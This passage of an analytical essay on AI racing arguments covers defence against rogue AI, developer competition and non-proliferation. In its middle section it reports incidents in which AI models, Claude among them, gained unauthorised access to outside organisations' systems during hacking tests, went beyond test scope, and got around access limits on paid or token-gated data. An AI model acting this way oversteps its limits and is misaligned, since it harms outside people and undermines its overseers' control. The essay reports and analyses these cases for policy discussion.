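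Stopping a rogue AI is much easier if its owner agrees. OpenAI shut down the tests once it understood what had happened. But an owner might not believe that its AI is dangerous, or might even want it to take over. Governments could give defensive AI more freedom to act without the owner's consent, but Otto and SammyDMartin warn that such rules could themselves threaten people.

The defenders' final difficulty is that an attacker may need to succeed in only one area. People often compare good security to slices of Swiss cheese, since each layer has holes but several layers together can stop an attack. An attack that must get through five independent layers, with a 50 per cent chance at each, succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. The odds are different if an attacker can take over by succeeding in any one of five separate areas, such as hacking or biology. Even with a 90 per cent chance of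 holding each area, defenders then have only a 59 per cent chance of holding all five.

Otto and SammyDMartin call this the "single domain theorem". It follows almost directly from the definition, so the disagreement is over whether success in any one area would be enough. A break-in at one company plainly would not be enough, but a sufficiently deadly engineered disease might be. Otto and SammyDMartin rate biology as strongly favouring attack and cybersecurity as moderately favouring it, though they admit these ratings are speculative. They recommend several layers of defence, but conclude that humanity could face an existential threat even if researchers solved alignment.

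Hugging Face's response shows that AI can be used successfully against rogue AI. The case for accelerating AI on these grounds is weaker, because the most dangerous rogue AI may be a laboratory's newest model. Defenders would then have to rely on older models that developers have had time to test. Faster progress could widen the gap between the newest model and the best one people have good reason to trust.

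### Claude's unintended actions and the response

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, have attacked outsiders. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. One case happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other cases as serious.

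The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem with Mythos 5, although the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 test runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In other cases, Claude got around limits on what it could read online, including data that required a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the earlier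 break-ins. But some happened while its own staff were using Claude, so flawed hacking tests cannot explain them all.

All these incidents count against premise 5, that building a defence does not itself create a comparable danger. The hacking tests were safety work, because developers need to know how dangerous a model is before they decide who may use it, but several still harmed outsiders. The damage was limited, and a determined criminal would probably have done more with the same access. A developer can also reduce the risk without giving up the model. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security for the incidents it had disclosed by August. It also blames Claude's motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, which are harder to fix.

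Official responses have focused on control. The AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests, and Anthropic briefed the White House about the October cases. In Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the bill names the incident as an example and would require large developers to be able to throttle their AI systems.

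Stronger isolation, constant monitoring and a reliable way to stop a model would all make premise 5 more plausible. None requires a more capable model, but they take time. OpenAI reports that its improvements came at significant cost and delayed its frontier research, so a developer rushing to build better defences would be tempted to skip them.

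## The argument that careful developers must stay ahead of reckless ones

Precautions take time, so a careful developer may fear that a less careful competitor will reach powerful AI first and cause a disaster. The careful developer may then conclude that staying ahead is its safest option. In this argument the threat comes from other developers, who may be dangerous without meaning any harm.

### Action risk and inaction risk

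Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) describes the choice using an imaginary company called Magma. Karnofsky helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy at the time. He has since joined Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

Karnofsky imagines an AI company, Magma, that leads the industry and expects that within a year it could build AI powerful enough to transform the world. If Magma builds it, the AI may have goals that nobody intended and take control from humanity, a danger Karnofsky calls action risk. If Magma holds back, a less careful developer may build the same kind of AI and cause the same catastrophe, which he calls inaction risk. He has compared the situation to a race through a minefield, where each runner wants to be in front but anyone who runs too fast may set off a mine that kills them all.

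Magma could use its lead to reduce inaction risk. Its AI could fix security flaws before a dangerous AI exploited them, help governments watch for dangerous projects, and speed up alignment research that Magma could share with competitors. But Karnofsky adds that this works only if Magma's safe systems, together with the people and resources behind them, are at least as powerful as the unsafe systems that others might deploy. Since others' systems keep improving, Magma might have to build several generations of AI and accept some action risk with each.

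The comparison can be written as an inequality. Suppose the careful developer's own AI has a chance *a* of causing a catastrophe. Other developers have a chance *i* of causing one if the careful developer stays out, and a chance *j* if it takes part. If the two dangers are independent, taking part is safer when

a + (1 − a) × j < i

Roughly, the danger the developer creates has to be smaller than the danger it removes. The figures in this table are invented.

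| What the careful developer does | Its own risk | Risk from others | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Takes part, and others carry on as before | 5% | 12% | 16.4% |
| Takes part, and others hurry | 5% | 18% | 22.1% |
| Takes part and hurries too much itself | 10% | 12% | 20.8% |

In the second row, the developer's defensive work cuts the risk from others by 8 percentage points, which outweighs the 5 per cent risk it adds. In the third row, competitors respond to the developer's arrival by testing their own models less, which removes most of the benefit. If the developer adds a 5 per cent risk, it makes the world safer only if the risk from others stays below 15.8 per cent. In the last row, competitors behave as well as in the second, but the race has made the developer itself less careful.

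Nobody can measure these risks to within a few percentage points, and an error of that size can change whether going ahead is the right choice. The developer making the estimate may also earn a great deal of money by going ahead. Karnofsky warns in a companion piece, *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, that a developer may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if it acts first.

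### How a new competitor changes the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between several teams to build powerful AI. Each team has some level of skill and chooses how much safety, *s*, to adopt, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

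Suppose the teams know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead of the second team by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*, for a payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It will therefore let the leader win only if *s* is no more than *d*/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level of *d*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, and still win.

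For example, if enmity is 1, a leader with a skill of 0.9 and a rival at 0.4 can maintain a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If a third team enters with a skill of 0.8, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90 per cent, even though the newcomer does not win.

Armstrong and colleagues find that more teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. Letting teams see how close their rivals are can also increase it, because it gives them more reason to cut corners.

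The model partly supports staying ahead, since a developer with a long lead can be more cautious, but it gives much less support to joining a close race. One reply is that every team in the model has the same attitude to risk, while a real newcomer might refuse to cut corners even if that meant losing. But the leader would relax only if the newcomer could prove how careful it was. The model also ends with the first success or disaster, whereas real developers release many AI systems and can learn from smaller accidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

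### Anthropic's reasons for building frontier models

Anthropic is the best-known company to justify its work partly in this way. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He said that if one company did not build it, others would do so "nearly as fast", and if democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible. Democracies could delay China by a few years by refusing to sell it chips, and spend some of that time building AI more carefully.

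If others would build the same AI nearly as fast, an additional careful company does not bring the danger much closer. But the company's lead must then be short, which leaves little time to use it for defence, so the company makes the world safer mainly by influencing how its competitors behave.

Amodei's case for staying ahead is mostly about states. He ranks the Chinese government first among those who might use AI to seize power, and AI companies fourth. He discusses terrorists separately. He argues that the few people who now have the skill to make a biological weapon rarely want to use one, because they tend to be disciplined and have a lot to lose. A powerful model could give that skill to someone who wants to kill.

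Amodei's main answer to this danger is to stop models from helping such people. Anthropic runs filters that block answers about biological weapons, and on some models they account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. He also wants research into vaccines and air purification, but warns that "our expectations on the defensive side should be limited", because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise treatment. His essay therefore offers little support for accelerating AI to defend against bioterrorism, though he is more hopeful about defence against hacking.

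By September, Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the Hugging Face incident, after which he feared that a similar but more capable group of agents might take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

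His plan has three parts. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree to limit the pace of development, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first part immediately. Outside evaluators could help with the problem in the racing model, since a competitor has more reason to believe them than to believe the company.

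In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic's "Race to the Top" strategy means setting an example that competitors feel pressure to follow, not rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. For instance, when a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few people have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

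Amodei admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field" (the third row of the table). He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and some competitors have adopted similar filters against biological weapons. But companies also follow each other in relaxing restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Its reviewers regarded this as a growing source of harm, though Amodei considers it important to supply AI to the armed forces of democracies.

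### Pivotal acts

Some people have proposed that a careful developer should use its lead to end the race. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that makes a large and lasting positive difference to humanity's future. In practice he usually means a single decisive use of AI that stops anybody else from building dangerous AI. His example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is an AI that destroys all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models. He used the example to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and did not recommend carrying it out. He argued that a weaker and safer AI would not be enough, because it would not stop the next developer.

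If a pivotal act were possible, it would be a very strong reason for a careful developer to build powerful AI first. But the developer would have to give an AI enough power to overrule the rest of the world, and nobody knows how to align such an AI reliably. Yudkowsky himself did not think any laboratory was close to managing this, and he has since called for an international ban on building superhuman AI.

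The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning such an act does harm. A company that intends to shut down its competitors by force gives them reason to fear it, hide their work and move faster, and governments may also see it as a threat. In the inequality, the plan raises the risk from others before the company has built anything. Critch would prefer that many institutions bring about the same outcome together, for example after someone has convincingly shown them how dangerous the technology is.

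Supporters of pivotal acts can reply that institutions may be too slow or may not agree. Karnofsky's companion piece proposes a compromise in which a respected international agency would monitor AI projects and recommend action against dangerous ones. In an emergency, governments could use cyberattacks or a credible threat of military force to stop those projects. As "a true last resort", Karnofsky can also imagine recommending the use of an AI that might cause a catastrophe, if others were about to deploy something worse. This compromise gives the decision to governments, so it depends less on one company's judgement, but it could still start a war.

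### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom has argued for much stronger policing because of what small groups might do with future technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, but Bostrom thinks this may have been luck. If anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from common materials, he argues, cities could not have survived, even if only one person in a million had wanted to use it.

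The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make its own devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will want to cause destruction.

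Bostrom concludes that if the hypothesis is true, the world would need extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. His extreme example is a world where everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs that someone is preparing a weapon. He acknowledges that such a system could make tyranny easier to impose and harder to escape.

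His argument gives AI a defensive purpose, because only software could watch so many people, but it doesn't show that a company should train a stronger model sooner. The policing would also require laws, equipment and a government people could trust with it, and it would have to be in place before the dangerous technology spread. If AI is itself that technology, accelerating it leaves less time to prepare. Amodei also worries that an overreaction to AI-driven terrorism could lead to "an autocratic surveillance state".

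The NSA's phone records also give some reason to doubt that watching everyone would work, since they did not help the agency discover any plots. But Bostrom's system would record what people do and say, which is far more revealing than a list of calls. It might catch more attackers while taking away much more of everyone's freedom.

### Which developer is the careful one?

Every developer can claim that it is more careful than its competitors. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because they did not want Google to control advanced AI. In 2021, seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they left mainly because they believed OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Musk started xAI in 2023 and also presented it as a safer alternative. The founders may have been sincere each time, but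 they added three competitors to the race.

Sincere developers can also be wrong. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers cases where several people can each take an action that affects everybody. The action goes ahead if even one of them overestimates its benefits. Suppose ten developers each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to build. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each party give weight to the judgement of the group before acting alone.

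Real developers share much of their evidence, so their errors are probably not independent and the figure would be lower. A careful developer could also reply that if somebody is likely to go ahead anyway, its own restraint will not prevent the disaster. That is fair, but ten developers could all say the same, and each would then be excusing its own recklessness by pointing to the others.

Outside assessments help somewhat in judging which developers are careful. In the same safety index, Anthropic ranked first of nine companies with a C+ (2.66), while xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) each received an F, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The reviewers relied on public data and on what the companies told them, so the index partly measures openness. The rankings also changed quickly, with xAI falling from fourth to seventh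 and Meta rising from sixth to fourth since the previous edition.

Even a perfect ranking of the companies would not show whether the best one should race, because its racing could make the others hurry and so make matters worse.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a statement attacking the company's claim to be the careful developer. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing "to build it first", weakening its safety pledges, and using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #86*).

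The signatories include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had ranked Anthropic first. Tegmark's signature is compatible with that ranking, since the highest-ranked company can still be unsafe. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that people who want AI built as fast as possible also signed, so signing does not imply wanting a slowdown.

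The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) accuses Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken safety bills. In February, Anthropic dropped its promises to pause on its own if safety required it. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* discusses the reasoning that a developer that paused alone would fall behind while doing little to reduce the overall risk. The newsletter describes a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up development, and faster development gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. This is a serious problem for the inaction-risk argument, which can justify abandoning almost any precaution that a competitor has not adopted.

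Replying to critics in general terms, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company has tried to create a "race to the top" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed. Nolan quotes the spokesperson as saying that Anthropic remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". Amodei had already defended the company's record in October. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's claims that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months for safety, turned away Chinese-controlled firms, and has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead.

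Those decisions are evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives something up for safety, but they do not show how much its success makes other developers hurry, which is the harder part of the criticism to answer. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Researchers can fear a company because it is the most capable as well as because it is the least careful.

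In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement, argues that anyone who builds dangerous technology because others would do it worse must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. He does not claim to know whether building it for that reason is ever right. Amodei's proposals for outside evaluators and legal speed limits go some way towards changing those circumstances. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it.

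### Cooperation and non-proliferation

The inequality compares taking part with staying out, but a developer or government may have better options than either. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025) that racing is not in the interest of even powerful states. They think it would increase the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear war, and leave too little time for safety research. They also doubt that the winner would gain complete dominance over the losers. They think cooperation, perhaps combined with careful deterrence, could secure most of the benefits with much less danger.

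The usual objection to an agreement is that a rival may cheat. That is a serious problem with states, and a gang would not sign at all. But gangs cannot train frontier models, so an agreement could still limit what they get if it covered the few developers who can. A reckless company is easier to control than a gang because it has offices, staff and large data centres that a government can inspect.

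*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the fullest case for keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors. Dan Hendrycks also runs CAIS, which organised the statement against Anthropic. The three propose deterrence between states, which would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. They propose non-proliferation measures for terrorists and other rogue actors, similar to the controls on nuclear, chemical and biological materials. Governments would track advanced chips, developers would protect their models' parameters ("weights") from theft, and safeguards would stop customers from using models to cause mass harm. They also want countries to keep building AI and remain competitive in it.

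These controls become weaker once open-weight models are only months behind the frontier.

| Measure | What it can still do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Keep thieves from getting the newest closed models | Take back a model that anyone can download |
| Controlling chips | Slow the training of the next open-weight model | Stop people from running a published model on chips they already have |
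| Safeguards on models | Make closed models harder to misuse | Reliably restrain someone who can retrain an open-weight model to remove them |

Chip controls probably have the most potential here, because they can take effect before a model exists. If they increased the lag from six months to twelve, defenders would have twice as long to prepare for each new capability. Faster training at the frontier would not achieve this by itself. Amodei calls chip controls perhaps the most important single action available, and believes China is several years behind in producing advanced chips. Yet Chinese open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier under American restrictions. The gap might have been smaller without the restrictions, but a follower that copies what already works needs fewer chips than the leader. Governments could also require cloud companies to check who rents large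 numbers of chips, which would make it harder for a gang to run the biggest open models.

Developers can make some safeguards harder to remove. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues left dangerous biology out of the text they used to train small open-weight models. The models lost little general ability and resisted extensive attempts to retrain them on the missing material. This is more promising than teaching a model to refuse after it has learned the material. But a user could still supply the missing information in a question, and the method may not work for hacking, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write it.

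The remaining option is for developers not to publish the weights of the most dangerous models. Few companies can train an open-weight model close to the frontier, so governments would have few developers to persuade, but they would need China's agreement because many of the strongest open-weight models come from there. Amodei is generally sceptical of international cooperation on AI, but thinks biological weapons may be an exception because "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." An agreement that covered hacking would be harder to reach, since states hack too and ordinary programmers want models with many of the same skills.
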